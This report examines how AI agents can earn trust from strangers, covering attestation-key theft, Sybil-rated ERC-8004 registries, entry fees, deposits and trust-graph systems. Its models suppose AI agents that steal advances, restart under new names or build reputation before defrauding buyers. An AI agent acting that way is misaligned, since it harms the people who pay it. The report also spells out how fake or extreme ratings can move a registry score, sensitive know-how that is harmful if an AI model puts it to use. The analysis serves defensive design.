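All these systems depend on the hardware's signing key staying secret. In September and October 2025, researchers disclosed two attacks, WireTap and TEE.fail, which showed that someone with physical access to a server could extract the key with about $1,000 of equipment. WireTap worked on an older generation of Intel servers, and TEE.fail extended the attack to newer Intel and AMD servers. SecurityWeek reports that keys stolen through TEE.fail can also help an attacker defeat the protection on Nvidia's GPUs. Intel says that a third attack, Battering RAM, gave researchers access to protected memory and could also expose attestation keys.

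With a stolen key, an attacker can sign an attestation for a program that the machine isn't running. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post by an engineer at the blockchain company Ritual, reports that the TEE.fail team used such a key to forge an attestation with nonsensical measurements, which passed Intel's verification at the highest trust level. It also reports that the WireTap team used a forged attestation to join a test version of Secret Network, a blockchain that processes confidential data, and received the network's secret seed.

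In the purchasing example, a forged attestation would pass every check in the exchange. The equipment costs far less than the $9,000 advance, even if the seller also has to buy a suitable server, and one stolen key can sign many attestations.

Both manufacturers replied that their products were never meant to withstand such physical attacks. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) restates this position, and AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) gives it as the reason the company plans no mitigations. According to the Ritual engineer, a software update can't repair the weakness, so it will last as long as the affected hardware stays in use.

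### Machines that strangers own

The manufacturers' reply is reasonable for a server in a guarded data center. An outsider would have to get past the guards, attach equipment to a running machine and retrieve the results without anyone noticing. If the purchasing agent trusts the company that runs such a data center and knows that a selling agent runs there, the 2025 attacks should change its assessment only a little.

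The reply fails when the seller keeps the server in its own office, because the person with physical access then gains from a forged attestation. *RFC 9334* says that a verifier may trust a device on its owner's premises but not "devices owned by others".

An ordinary attestation from an Intel or AMD chip doesn't reveal where the machine is. The Ritual engineer points out that anyone can download Google's published startup software, run it on a machine at home, and get an attestation that looks just like one from Google's data center. The relying agent therefore needs separate evidence of who controls the machine, and there are several ways to provide it:

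- *Proof of Cloud* (2025) links the TEE's attestation to evidence from a second security component in the same machine, so that an attacker can't combine valid attestations from different machines. The researchers tested it on Google Cloud.
- An industry group, also called Proof of Cloud, sends people to confirm that a provider controls a particular machine. This is hard to do for large numbers of machines.
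- Intel has specified a signed statement in which a hosting company confirms that it controls a machine. The tools for using it were not yet available when the Ritual engineer wrote.
- Amazon's Nitro system produces attestations only on Amazon's own servers, and Amazon signs them. A stranger can't produce one at home, but the relying agent has to trust Amazon.

Both the OpenClaw system and the attestable audits ran on Nitro. Omega runs on AMD chips that anyone can buy, so an unfamiliar agent that presents an Omega attestation should also have to prove where its server is.

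The WireTap researchers recommended that networks stop letting arbitrary parties join as trusted members based on an attestation. According to the Ritual engineer, every network that published a response either already had other controls on who could join or added them. An attestation from a stranger's own machine therefore still depends on provenance. Unless a trusted host vouches for the machine, a relying agent should treat the attestation as little more than the stranger's own claim.

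### Claims about the physical world

The Centre for Cryptographic Trust Infrastructure (CCTI) launched in Britain on November 9, 2026, to help agents prove claims about organizations and physical processes to counterparts they have no history with. In its main example, which closely resembles the pump seal purchase, a supplier's agent tells a manufacturer's agent that the supplier's product meets the specification, its carbon footprint is low and its finances are sound. The manufacturer's agent can't check these claims because the records behind them are confidential.

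CCTI plans to attest to the source of each piece of data, then combine these attestations into proofs that don't reveal the data. For example, a supplier might prove that its cash reserves exceed a set amount without disclosing its accounts. The centre has a £2.4 million grant from ARIA, the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. According to ARIA's *Scaling Trust*, the wider program has nearly £50 million to help AI agents coordinate securely.

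CCTI hypothesizes that such proofs will let agents reach agreements that humans, or agents without cryptography, would not, but it has not yet published a test of this. The proofs will also be only as reliable as the original data. A signed reading can identify the meter that produced it, but someone may have attached the meter to the wrong machine. And even if the seal company proves that it has 500 seals in its warehouse, it can still sell them to somebody else after it receives the $9,000.

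## An open registry where anyone can register and rate: ERC-8004

ERC-8004 is a standard for public registers of agents and the ratings others give them. A seller without attested hardware or a well-known owner can use such a register to show a purchasing agent how earlier customers rated it. De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis proposed the standard in August 2025 (*ERC-8004*) for agents that work across organizations and have no history with each other. The registers have been running on Ethereum, a public blockchain, since January 2026. *AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026) reports that by October operators had registered more than 550,000 agents in blockchain-based markets.

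### The three registries

A blockchain is a ledger with identical copies on many computers. Anyone can add an entry by paying a network fee, and nobody can delete an old one. Ethereum's ledger also holds programs called smart contracts, and each ERC-8004 registry is one. People and software use the registries through accounts, each controlled by whoever holds its private key. Anyone can create as many accounts as they like, for free and without giving a name.

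The Identity Registry gives each agent a number and links it to a registration file. The operator writes this file, which lists the agent's name, description and services, much like an A2A Agent Card. Registering costs only the network fee, and it proves only that the holder of a key controls the agent's number. Ethereum's *ERC-8004*, a later revision of the proposal, acknowledges that registration can't guarantee that the advertised services work or are harmless. The owner can also sell the number, and its ratings go with it. *What is ERC-8004?* (Singh, 2026) therefore advises developers to check for changes of ownership before relying on an agent's history.

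The Reputation Registry lets any account rate an agent, except the agent's owner and operators. A rating consists of a number, up to two tags, and an optional link to a file with more detail, such as proof that the reviewer paid for a service.

The Validation Registry is for checks on particular pieces of work. An agent could ask an outside checker to repeat a calculation or verify an attestation, and the checker would record a result from 0 to 100. But in April QuickNode's *Contract addresses + ABIs* (2026) listed this registry only on test networks, and Singh reported in September that the developers had withdrawn it for rework. Ratings are therefore the only record of conduct in the official registries on the main networks.

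### No official score

The Reputation Registry stores ratings but doesn't calculate an official score from them. A relying agent chooses which reviewers and tags to include, and the contract returns the average. Singh traces the lack of an official score to the public discussion of the proposal, where participants argued that a single number would encourage manipulation and give too much power to whoever calculated it.

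A newcomer has no ratings to average, so each relying agent must also choose its own prior. QuickNode's *ERC-8004 Explorer*, a website for browsing the registries, gives an agent with no ratings and no completed validations a score of 0 rather than a neutral starting value. A separate proposal, Ethereum's *ERC-8126*, would add a common risk score from 0 to 100.

The first draft of ERC-8004 required an agent to authorize a customer before the customer could rate it. The later revision kept this rule and also limited scores to between 0 and 100. The current version has neither rule. Authorization would have kept out a competitor who wanted to damage a seller's record, but a dishonest seller could still have authorized its own accounts and refused to authorize a buyer it planned to cheat.

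### How many registered agents work

*Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026; latest version October) is the first study of ERC-8004 across several blockchains. It covers all 173,473 registrations up to May 13, 2026 on Ethereum and two networks with lower fees, BNB Smart Chain (BSC) and Base.

The researchers tried to download each agent's registration file and checked whether it carried the standard's exact identifier and listed at least one service. Only 3% of agents on Ethereum, 4% on BSC and 15% on Base passed. The paper's summary calls these services "live", but the test doesn't check whether they respond, so the share that would answer a request may be lower. On the other hand, the test excludes any working agent whose file has a slightly different identifier.

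On Ethereum, 53% of agents had no link to a file. On BSC, most files were valid, but few listed a service and many were copies. One description, "AI-driven multi-chain trading agent with on-chain reputation", appeared in the files of 49,187 agents, almost all of them on BSC. The description is template text, so it gives a relying agent little reason to trust any particular agent that uses it.

An empty registration can be honest, since some platforms register agents in bulk and hand them out later. One account on Base, associated with the platform Nookplot, transferred 6,909 of its 6,975 registrations to other accounts. But among Ethereum agents that started without a link and later added one, 92% did so within a day, so an agent that has been empty for a week will probably stay empty.

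### Who rates whom

A new account needs some of the network's own currency to pay fees. Xiong and colleagues traced the first currency each reviewer received back to its source. They flagged reviewers with a common source as coordinated, because someone who creates many accounts for a Sybil attack often funds them all from one place. They then removed the flagged reviewers' ratings to see what remained.

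| | Ethereum | BSC | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with at least one rating | 1,559 | 4,310 | 28,592 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Reviewers flagged as coordinated | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Ratings from flagged reviewers | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| Rated agents left with no ratings | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

On BSC, one account funded 20 reviewers who wrote 21,863 ratings of 312 agents. Those ratings made up about three-quarters of all ratings on the network, and 73% of them were scores of 70.

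The method can flag innocent reviewers, because two strangers who bought their first currency from the same exchange may share a funder. Zhang and colleagues describe no step that removes exchanges' accounts, and they accordingly call the flagged groups "candidate" campaigns. The method also ignores funding by smart contracts, so it can miss coordinated reviewers. On Base, Xiong and colleagues separately found an operator who had funded 80 accounts through a contract. Each account gave ten agents a score of 100, and 79 of the 80 then made no further transactions. Behavior like this makes it hard to doubt that large-scale coordination occurs, though the exact percentages are uncertain.

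*Does ERC-8004 Form an Agent-to-Agent Trust Network?* (OB-David) covers only Ethereum, up to June 9. About 95% of agents had no clients, and only 35 of more than 34,000 had more than four. A newcomer with a neutral prior needs eight good reports to reach a trust score of 0.9. At most 35 agents on Ethereum could have had eight reports from different clients, even if every report was honest and favorable.

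OB-David also found that registered agents rarely rate each other and concluded that people still provide most of the feedback. The data don't fully support that conclusion, since reviewers don't have to register and a program can rate from an ordinary account. The 80 accounts on Base, for example, appear to be run by a script.

### Why the ratings can't serve as a trust signal

Xiong and colleagues give three reasons: the scores aren't comparable, few are tied to a verifiable transaction, and manipulating an average costs almost nothing.

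The contract accepts nearly any number, and reviewers submit star ratings, percentages, yes-or-no answers and dollar amounts. Suppose the pump seal seller gets 95 out of 100 for quality, 4 out of 5 in a review, and 1 for "reachable", where 1 means yes. All three ratings are good, but their average is 33. If somebody then records revenue of $1,640, which is about the mean for that tag on Base, the average rises to 435.

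Even ratings with the same tag may use different scales. On Ethereum, ratings tagged "review" had a median of 4 and a maximum of 100, so a 4 could mean four stars out of five or four points out of a hundred. For response times, a higher number means a slower agent. SATI's *Agent Reputation Guide* suggests a scale for each tag, such as 20 points per star, but the contract doesn't enforce these scales.

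Tags can also mislead readers about what the reviewer measured. In June 2026 an agent that is supposed to detect Sybil attacks received a 95 for "successRate". In the rating's file, which QuickNode displays, the reviewer reports examining the agent's registration and card and confirming that it responded, but doesn't mention testing whether it could detect an attack.

The ratings have just as little evidence behind them. Depending on the network, 98.7% to 100% of ratings came with neither proof of payment nor a link to a task. Xiong and colleagues also found that only 6.2% of reviewers on Base had ever made the kind of digital-dollar payment that agents make through x402, a common payment protocol.

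Singh recommends relying on ratings with proof of payment, but the registry doesn't verify the proof, so a reviewer can write anything in the proof field. On Base, flagged reviewers wrote 92.6% of the ratings that claimed such proof, the same share as for ratings with no evidence. To check the proof, an agent would have to find the payment on the blockchain and confirm that it went to the right seller. Even then, a seller could pay itself from another account.

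A manipulator can move an agent's average rating to any chosen value with a single rating. If an agent has n ratings averaging m, a new rating of (n + 1)t − nm changes the average to t. The most-rated agent in the study had 1,552 ratings averaging 99.9, and one rating of about −155,000 would reduce its score to zero.

Limiting ratings to between 0 and 100 would stop that trick but not repeated perfect ratings. The median agent needed one extra rating of 100 to reach an average of 90, and between 68% and 88% of agents, depending on the network, needed five or fewer. The median fee for a rating was $0.055 on Ethereum, $0.0042 on BSC and $0.0027 on Base. QuickNode's explorer counts each rating as an interaction and reports high confidence in an agent's score after 50 interactions, which cost less than 14 cents at Base's median fee.

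The ratings are also inconsistent across networks. If they measured how good an agent is, an agent rated on two networks should score similarly on both. Xiong and colleagues found almost no correlation among 159 agents rated on both BSC and Base. Nearly all of them scored between 90 and 100 on BSC, which leaves little room for a correlation, but the same agents ranged from 40 to 100 on Base.

### What to conclude from a perfect rating

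Suppose the pump seal seller has ten perfect ratings on Base, which it could have bought for less than three cents in total. If the purchasing agent counts each rating as a successful deal, the standard formula gives 11/12, or 0.92, which is above the 0.9 threshold for paying $9,000 in advance.

A more careful purchasing agent would ask how likely it is that the ratings are real. On Base, reviewers that the study didn't flag wrote 7.4% of ratings. Suppose there is a 7.4% chance that all ten ratings come from genuine customers, and that otherwise they are fake and carry no information. The probability of delivery is then

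0.074 × 0.92 + 0.926 × 0.5 = 0.53.

The ten ratings raised the prior by only 0.03, and a single perfect rating would raise it by about 0.01. Both figures are high estimates, because an unflagged reviewer may also be fake. The purchasing agent would have to be 96% sure that the ten ratings were genuine for them to raise the prior to 0.9.

The purchasing agent should therefore decide as it would without the ratings, refusing to pay in advance but accepting payment on delivery.

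Fake praise isn't good evidence against a seller either, because the seller may not have asked for it. On Base, flagged reviewers had rated 98.5% of the rated agents that had no registration file, although nobody could have learned from the registry how to hire those agents. Someone seems to have rated agents in bulk, whatever their quality. On Ethereum, by contrast, flagged reviewers had rated 81% of the rated agents with a valid file and a service, compared with 26% of rated agents overall. Where such agents also had other ratings, removing the flagged ones lowered the median agent's score by 15.9 points. That looks more like deliberate promotion, but it doesn't show who paid for it.

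Bad ratings need the same caution, since a competitor can buy one for the same few cents. But an agent that ignores them all will also miss complaints from buyers the seller really cheated, because those look the same as the fakes. A rating becomes useful when the relying agent has its own reason to trust the reviewer. For example, if one of the manufacturer's long-standing partners has rated the seller from an account that the manufacturer recognizes, the purchasing agent can ask the contract for that partner's ratings alone.

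### The case for the registry

The standard's proposers warn that Sybil attacks can inflate the reputation of fake agents, and the contract calculates an average only after the caller supplies a list of reviewers. They expect other services to work out which reviewers deserve trust, and they never presented the raw average as a trust score. Singh argues that the registry should be judged on a narrower aim, which is to put signals about agents in one public place and format instead of scattering them across private databases.

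By that measure ERC-8004 has had some success, since researchers used its open data to find the coordinated reviewers. A private marketplace could have the same problem without outsiders seeing it. But Xiong and colleagues report that the expected systems for judging reviewers don't exist yet, so a developer who connects an agent to the registry today has to build one or do without.

Much of what agents do also isn't recorded on a blockchain. Xiong and colleagues couldn't tell a customer who paid by card or used a free service from one who had never dealt with the agent. People who replied to OB-David's post similarly suggested that the sparse network of ratings might reflect what gets recorded rather than how much agents trust each other. OB-David largely agreed and added that Ethereum's high fees discourage people from recording anything there.

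So the study may underestimate how many registered agents do real work, and it doesn't show that anyone lost money because of a false rating. These limits don't make the ratings more useful to a stranger, though, because the purchasing agent sees the same public records as the researchers and can't take into account a seller's honest deals that nobody recorded.

### Proposed changes

Xiong and colleagues make six recommendations for the next revision of the standard.

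| Problem | Proposed change |
|---|---|
| Empty registrations | Define one test for a working registration, and hide agents that fail it from search results |
| Scores on different scales | Give each tag a fixed unit and range, and create one standard tag for overall ratings |
| Averages that one rating can move | Use the median or drop extreme values, and limit how much each reviewer counts |
| Ratings without evidence | Require a verifiable payment or task, or at least show how many ratings have one |
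| Cheap influence | Make it cost more to change a score that controls more money |
| Many accounts with one owner | Group reviewers by who funded them, and cap each group's influence |

They sent their main findings to the standard's proposers and revised the paper in response to the feedback. The October version still directs all six recommendations at future revisions of the standard, and it reports only partial adoption, in other developers' software. The Nuwa project's modified contracts limit ratings to between 0 and 100, and QuickNode's explorer leaves out values outside that range. Helixa, a scoring service on Base, ignores the raw average and calculates its own score. These fixes help only the people who use that software.

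Some of the changes would also help less than they seem to. Using a median would keep one absurd rating from skewing the score, but an attacker could still outvote the honest reviewers. For the agent with 1,552 ratings, that would take about 1,553 fake ones, which would cost roughly $4 at Base's median fee. Capping the number of ratings per reviewer would prevent one account from writing them all, so the attacker would use more accounts. Grouping those accounts by funder would help unless the attacker funded each one separately, for example through an exchange.

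Making influence more expensive would address this more directly, but people disagree about whether the standard should do so. In the forum thread *ERC-8004*, one participant argued that a built-in deposit would suit too few kinds of agents and that users should choose their own safeguards.

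## Entry fees, deposits and trusted starting points

A deposit is one of several ways to make newcomers give something up in exchange for trust. The aim is to make whitewashing, or escaping a bad record by taking a new identifier, unprofitable. In systems such as Microsoft's AgentMesh, a new identifier erases most penalties. *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) analyzes how easily replaced identities harm a community, including its honest members.

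### Why cheap names make newcomers suspect

In their model, a large population plays a prisoner's dilemma in rounds, with players paired at random each round. If both cooperate, each gets 1 point. If both cheat, each gets nothing. If only one cheats, it gets 2 points and its partner loses 1. After every round, a fixed share of the players leaves and the same number of new ones arrives. Everyone can see what each name has done, but a player can take a new name at any time for free, and nobody can then tell that player from a real newcomer.

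If players couldn't change names, cooperation would be easy to maintain. Everyone would cooperate with newcomers and punish anyone who had cheated in the previous round. If players can change names for free, this fails, because a cheat can take its 2 points and come back as a newcomer. The players could instead threaten to stop cooperating permanently as soon as anyone cheats, but that works only if nobody ever makes a mistake, such as pressing the wrong key.

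A system of dues does survive mistakes. Established players cooperate with each other but cheat newcomers some of the time, and newcomers put up with it until they are established too. This makes it not worthwhile to cheat and then start again under a new name. If a tenth of the players leave each round, Friedman and Resnick's formula implies that established players cheat in about 58% of their meetings with newcomers, and the community loses about 5% of the points it could have had. If a fifth leave, it loses about 11%.

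Friedman and Resnick prove that in a large population where players occasionally make mistakes, no stable arrangement does significantly better than dues, in which newcomers let established players cheat them. An established player must always expect to do enough better than a newcomer that it won't abandon its name and start again under a new one, and a real newcomer gets the same treatment as a returning cheat. Dues waste some value, because an established player gains 1 point by cheating a newcomer instead of cooperating, while the newcomer loses 2. Making newcomers start with small deals would waste more, because nobody would gain what the newcomers gave up.

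Real communities collect dues in various ways. On eBay, a seller might wait for a new buyer's check to clear before shipping, but ship to an established buyer at once. In online trades of cards for the game Magic, the trader without a reputation had to send first. In the purchasing example, payment on delivery likewise makes the unknown seller ship the pump seals first and bear the risk of not getting paid.

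### Who can afford an entry fee

A community can charge for new names instead. A fee transfers money without destroying value, and newcomers who pay it can be full members from the start. Cheats also pay more than honest members, who pay only once, because they must pay again each time they take a new name.

Entry fees are hard to set because the same fee is a bigger loss to a poor player than to a wealthy one. Friedman and Resnick give an example in which players stay for ten rounds on average and poor players value money 100 times as much as wealthy ones. Cheating once gains a player 1 point. A wealthy cheat has a one in ten chance of leaving before it needs a new name, so the fee must be about 111 units of money to cancel that gain. To a poor player, that fee is a loss of 111 points, but a whole stay in the community is worth only 10. Joining would be worthwhile for poor players only if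 the fee were at most 10 units, which a wealthy cheat would value at a tenth of a point, too little to cancel the gain from cheating.

The objection to entry fees is stronger for agents, because a fraudster after a $9,000 advance can still profit after paying a $500 registration fee, while a student who has written a useful translation agent may not be able to afford it.

### When an agent does better by cheating

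*Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) models an agent's choice between working honestly and stealing, from the agent's side. The agent's reputation score and the depth of its record determine how much business it gets. In each period, it can work honestly, choosing how much effort to put in and earning a fee on that business. Or it can steal a share of the money it handles and continue from a worse position, usually under a new name with almost no reputation.

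The agent compares the total value of each course of action, using a discount factor to reduce the value of later income. With a weekly discount factor of 0.95, a dollar received next week counts as 95 cents today.

Suppose an agent earns $20 a week. Its future earnings are worth 20/(1 − 0.95), or $400. If it steals and restarts under a name that earns nothing for ten weeks, its future earnings are worth 400 × 0.95¹⁰, or about $240. Restarting costs it about $160, so any theft worth more than that is profitable. A large enough deposit, which the agent loses if it steals, can remove that profit. The table shows the result for different waiting periods, to the nearest $10.

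| Weeks without income under a new name | Cost of restarting | Value of entering for an honest newcomer | Deposit needed to deter a $500 theft |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0 | $400 | $500 |
| 10 | $160 | $240 | $340 |
| 26 | $290 | $110 | $210 |
| 52 | $370 | $30 | $130 |

If everyone trusts newcomers at once, a thief loses nothing by restarting under a new identity, and only the deposit deters theft. A longer wait before newcomers are trusted deters more theft, but honest newcomers lose as much from it as returning thieves do. For example, a ten-week wait reduces the value of entering from $400 to $240, so a developer who needs $300 to build and launch an agent will not enter.

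A waiting period alone can't protect a $9,000 advance to this agent, because its future earnings are worth only $400 and waiting can't cost it more than that. With a ten-week wait, the deposit would have to be about $8,840. A seller earning about $1,120 a week would need no deposit, since restarting with the same wait would cost it $9,000. The payment a record can protect therefore depends on how much honest income the record brings in, which a trust score doesn't show.

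A better reputation can also make theft more tempting, because it brings in more money to steal. In the model, this happens when reputation changes very slowly and the share of the business an agent can steal exceeds a threshold, which is its fee divided by one minus the discount factor. Gatta and colleagues mostly assume that an agent can steal 70% of the money it handles and earns a fee of 6%. With a discount factor of 0.95, the threshold is 1.2, which is above 0.7, so a growing reputation makes the agent more careful. With a discount factor of 0.9, the threshold is 0.6, which is below 0.7, so a growing reputation makes theft more attractive. A rule meant to reward honest agents by raising their payment limits along with their scores can therefore make them more tempted to steal.

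Gatta and colleagues also calculated that theft generally paid in more situations when thieves could keep their old name with a lower score than when they had to start again from almost nothing. Taking a few points off a thief's score may therefore deter theft less than expulsion, even when new names are free. The model uses no data from real markets and assumes that agents calculate these payoffs correctly.

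### What a deposit costs an honest agent

An honest agent gets its deposit back, so the cost is what it could have earned with the money in the meantime. If that is 0.1% a week, the $340 deposit costs the agent 34 cents a week out of its $20.

At 5% a week, the deposit costs $17 a week. The agent then earns only $3 a week and has little honest income left to lose, so the deposit no longer deters the $500 theft. A larger deposit doesn't help, because a $400 deposit uses up all the agent's income and deters only thefts of up to $400. Gatta and colleagues exclude such cases from their main results but warn that very large deposits could defeat their own purpose. They also show that a larger deposit leads an honest agent to put in less effort, because each additional customer brings in less profit. So they recommend the smallest deposit that prevents theft, preferably in an asset that earns a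 return while the agent can't use it.

Somebody also has to decide when an agent forfeits its deposit. Friedman and Resnick prefer fees because they need no authority to judge conduct. Software can check a calculation that anyone can repeat, but with pump seals somebody has to establish whether the box arrived and what was in it. If the judge recognizes only half of all thefts, the deposit must double to $680. If the buyer receives the forfeited money, a dishonest buyer has a reason to claim that good seals never came.

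### EigenTrust and its pre-trusted peers

Newcomers can also get trust from members that the system already trusts. *The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks*, by Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina, presents an early method of this kind for file-sharing networks, where malicious peers (users' computers) answered requests with fake or infected files.

Each peer counts its good downloads from every other peer, subtracts the bad ones, and sets negative results to zero. It then divides the results by their total, so that its trust in others always adds up to 1. Without this step, a malicious peer could give its friends a score of a million. The global trust t of peer i is

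t_i = (1 − a)(c_1i·t_1 + c_2i·t_2 + … + c_ni·t_n) + a·p_i

where c_1i is the share of peer 1's trust that goes to peer i, and so on for all n peers. A peer's opinion therefore counts in proportion to its own trust. The last term gives a fixed share, a, of all trust to a few pre-trusted peers, such as the network's designers, and p_i is peer i's part of that share. For everyone else p_i is zero. The software repeats the calculation until the values stop changing, which took fewer than ten rounds in a test with 1,000 peers.

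Suppose a network has four peers. A peer pre-trusted by the designer and an honest peer trust each other, while two malicious peers trust only each other. If the designer's fixed share, a, is 0.1, the malicious pair ends up with no trust, because none reaches it from outside. If one of the malicious peers then supplies some genuine files and the honest peer gives it 10% of its trust, the pair ends up with 30% of all trust, because the two pass what they receive back and forth. Without the designer's fixed share, they would end up with all of it.

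A newcomer starts with a trust of zero. A peer with a bad record also has zero, so it gains nothing from a new name. To give newcomers a chance, the software picks a peer with zero trust for 10% of downloads, but peers with bad records share that 10%. If nine of them and one honest newcomer, all with zero trust, answer the same request, the software has a 1% chance of picking the newcomer.

Kamvar and colleagues simulated 63 good peers, three of them trusted from the start, and added malicious ones until they made up 70% of the network. When the malicious peers acted independently, fake files stayed at around 10% of downloads. Good peers' own mistakes would have caused about half of that. The researchers assumed that the peers computing the scores did so correctly. An organized group with more than 40% of the peers could corrupt the scores. They suggest charging for entry to stop one attacker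 from creating that many peers.

They also considered malicious peers that divide the work, with some supplying only genuine files and passing the trust they earn to others that supply only fakes. Donato, Paniccia and colleagues report that EigenTrust performs poorly against an attack by two kinds of malicious peer. For a trading agent, the equivalent would be an honest-looking supplier that exists only to recommend a fraudulent one.

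The method depends on choosing the pre-trusted peers well, but Kamvar and colleagues leave open how to choose them. If one of them belongs to a malicious group, the fixed share of trust goes to that group. Even honest pre-trusted peers have a lot of power, since they decide whose first contributions count.

### Buying initial trust in AgentValve

Zhang and colleagues put a price on the introduction. In their payment system, AgentValve, trust is an amount of money. If a manufacturer trusts a supplier for $50 and the supplier trusts a seller for $30, the manufacturer can pay the seller up to $30 along that route, and it can combine several routes for a larger payment. The money goes to the seller immediately, while the system reserves the same amount of trust on every link of the route. What happens next depends on the buyer's review:

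- After a good review, the reserved trust becomes available again, and the buyer now also trusts the seller directly for the amount it paid.
- After a bad review, the reserved trust is gone for good.
- If the buyer gives no review before a deadline, the reserved trust becomes available again, but the buyer doesn't add any.

A new seller has no incoming links, so nobody can pay it. It can buy a link from a TrustRoot, a member that the system assumes to be honest. For a non-refundable fee of $20, the seller gets $20 of trust. No one examines the seller, but each TrustRoot can sell only a limited amount of trust.

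This price removes the profit from the simplest fraud. A thief that buys $20 of trust, takes a $20 payment and disappears gains nothing, and it can't do better by splitting the fee among a hundred names. An honest seller can use the same $20 of trust again after each good review, so its fee supports many sales. The pump seal seller would have to pay a $9,000 fee to take the $9,000 advance on purchased trust alone.

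The $20 fee doesn't prevent a patient fraud. Suppose the seller delivers honestly to ten new buyers, who each pay $20 and leave a good review. It now has $20 of trust from the TrustRoot and $200 of trust from the buyers, so it can take $220 in new payments and deliver nothing. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee limits the possible loss at any one moment, not the total over time. They also note that a buyer may not discover a fraud before its review is due. If seals take three weeks to arrive and reviews are due after one, the trust becomes available again and the seller can steal the same amount twice more before the first buyer notices.

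To test the guarantee, the researchers built a network of 1,055 agents from about six months of Ethereum transactions. They labelled parts of it malicious and attached up to 10,000 fake identities to each part. The amount honest agents could lose didn't change. Under two simpler rules, one that adds up good reviews and one that adds up the value of past sales, it rose 10,000-fold. The loss stayed the same by design, because every payment to a fake identity must pass through a link from an honest agent, and the attacker can't create those links.

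The protection also blocked many harmless payments. The researchers tried 100 payments between random pairs of agents in the Ethereum network, none worth more than about $12. Even with routes of up to ten links, AgentValve allowed only half of them. For 44 of the 100, the network didn't contain enough trust on any combination of routes. In denser artificial networks, where every agent trusted six others, nearly all payments went through. A young market would block many honest newcomers' sales. The checks are cheap, at $0.04 to $0.21 for a payment over a single link.

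A malicious buyer can also leave bad reviews that use up the trust between honest agents. With routes of up to 16 links, the buyer can destroy as much as $15 of trust for every dollar it has paid to honest sellers. In the Ethereum network, the highest average loss was $3.60 per dollar, because low-capacity links limited the attack.

The TrustRoots are gatekeepers even though they approve nobody individually, because whoever sets their budgets decides how many newcomers can enter. A rich attacker could buy up the whole budget to keep competitors out. The design also depends on TrustRoots being honest, since a dishonest one could refund its friends' fees.

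### Ranking sellers from payment records

In *Anduin*, Ramji, Zeng and colleagues (2026) try to do without fees, reviews and gatekeepers by ranking sellers from payments that agents have already made through x402. They work at Circle, which issues the digital dollar USDC. The records cover 66.1 million payments over 157 days, with a median of one cent and a total of $6.1 million.

The software ranks an unfamiliar seller for a purchasing agent by looking for other buyers that have paid both that seller and a service the agent already uses. The seller's score is roughly the amount of money that could flow along these connections if each could carry only as much as the buyer paid. An attacker can create any number of buyers and have them pay its own seller, which costs only transaction fees. But to connect them to the agent, it must pay services the agent uses. Ramji and colleagues prove that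 the attacker's score can't exceed what it spends on those services, however many identities it creates.

The researchers tested the rankings on 813 buyers that paid an established seller for the first time in the 30 days after the ranking date. For each buyer, the software ranked an average of 381 sellers. They checked how often it put the buyer's actual next choice first, and how much an attacker would have to spend to rank high for all 813 buyers.

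| Method | Buyer's next choice ranked first | Cost of first place | Cost of a place in the top 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total number of buyers | 3.7% | $217,539 | $310 |
| Number of buyers in common | 23.2% | $358 | $50 |
| Amount spent by buyers in common | 12.1% | $0.02 | $0.02 |
| Anduin, most accurate version | 22.8% | $8,259 | $554 |

Anduin was about as accurate as counting buyers in common and 23 times as expensive to manipulate. The $8,259 cost of manipulation is 20% of what the 813 buyers had spent in 90 days, but only about $10 per buyer. Reaching first place with the biggest spender would cost $291, or 2.3% of what that buyer had spent, which would be worth paying for a seller hoping for a $9,000 advance.

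The attacker may also recover some of the money's value, because it receives the services it pays for. Ramji and colleagues count every payment to an honest service as lost, but if the attacker needed the data or computing time anyway, staging the payments costs it only the fees. This is still a considerable improvement on the ERC-8004 registries, where most of the reviewers that researchers flagged as coordinated needed to pay little more than a network fee.

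The test measured whether the software could predict buyers' choices, not whether those choices were good. The payment records don't show whether a seller delivered. If a fraudulent seller takes money from ten honest buyers, Anduin counts all ten payments in the seller's favor. The proof leaves out such payments because it assumes that honest buyers pay only for genuine service. This may not matter much for one-cent data requests, since a cheated buyer soon stops paying, but it does for a single large order.

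A new seller has no rating until another buyer with a connection to the purchasing agent has paid it. If the purchasing agent is new, no seller has a rating. Anduin therefore doesn't provide a prior trust score for a true newcomer. Ramji and colleagues suggest that new buyers start with a list of vetted sellers, but this means relying on a gatekeeper again.

### Binding agents to people

All these schemes put a price on a new identity. The alternative is to bind every agent to a human principal, so that its identity can't be replaced. Companies can't easily arrange this on their own, according to *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), an August report for Australia's industry department. A company can control its own agents, and a group of companies can agree on common rules, but no central authority governs the agents that meet on the open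 internet. The report lists standards for agent identity among the missing infrastructure that other safeguards depend on.

Friedman and Resnick showed how such a binding could work without revealing who the person is. A trusted intermediary gives each person one permanent identifier for each community. It uses a blind signature, which resembles signing a sealed envelope with carbon paper inside:

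1. The person's software creates a new identifier, hides it with a random number, and sends it to the intermediary with proof of the person's real identity.
2. The intermediary checks that this person has never had an identifier for that community, then signs the hidden one without seeing it.
3. The person's software removes the random number. The signature remains valid, and the person can now show the identifier to anyone.

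The intermediary knows that the person has an identifier but not which one. It could guess by watching which identifier first appears right after a request, so a cautious person waits a while before using a new identifier. Permanent identifiers are optional, but other participants treat anyone without one as untrustworthy.

If identifiers are permanent, an agent that earns $20 a week can't steal and then restart, so a thief loses its whole future of $400 instead of $160. Because nobody can return as a newcomer, others can also trust newcomers at once, which saves an honest one the $160. Fees and waiting periods can't do both. Permanent identifiers still don't protect the manufacturer's $9,000 advance from a seller with only $400 to lose. For that, the manufacturer needs a deposit or the name of someone it can take to court, and requiring a name gives up the anonymity.

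Limiting each person to one identifier also suits agents less well than players in a game. One person may run fifty agents for different purposes, and a company's agents may not belong to any one person. The score would then have to belong to the principal, and all of its agents would share the consequences when one cheats. Fraudsters could also buy identifiers from other people. If someone who never intends to trade sells one for $50, and everyone trusts newcomers immediately, a fraudster can start over for $50 and profit from any larger theft.
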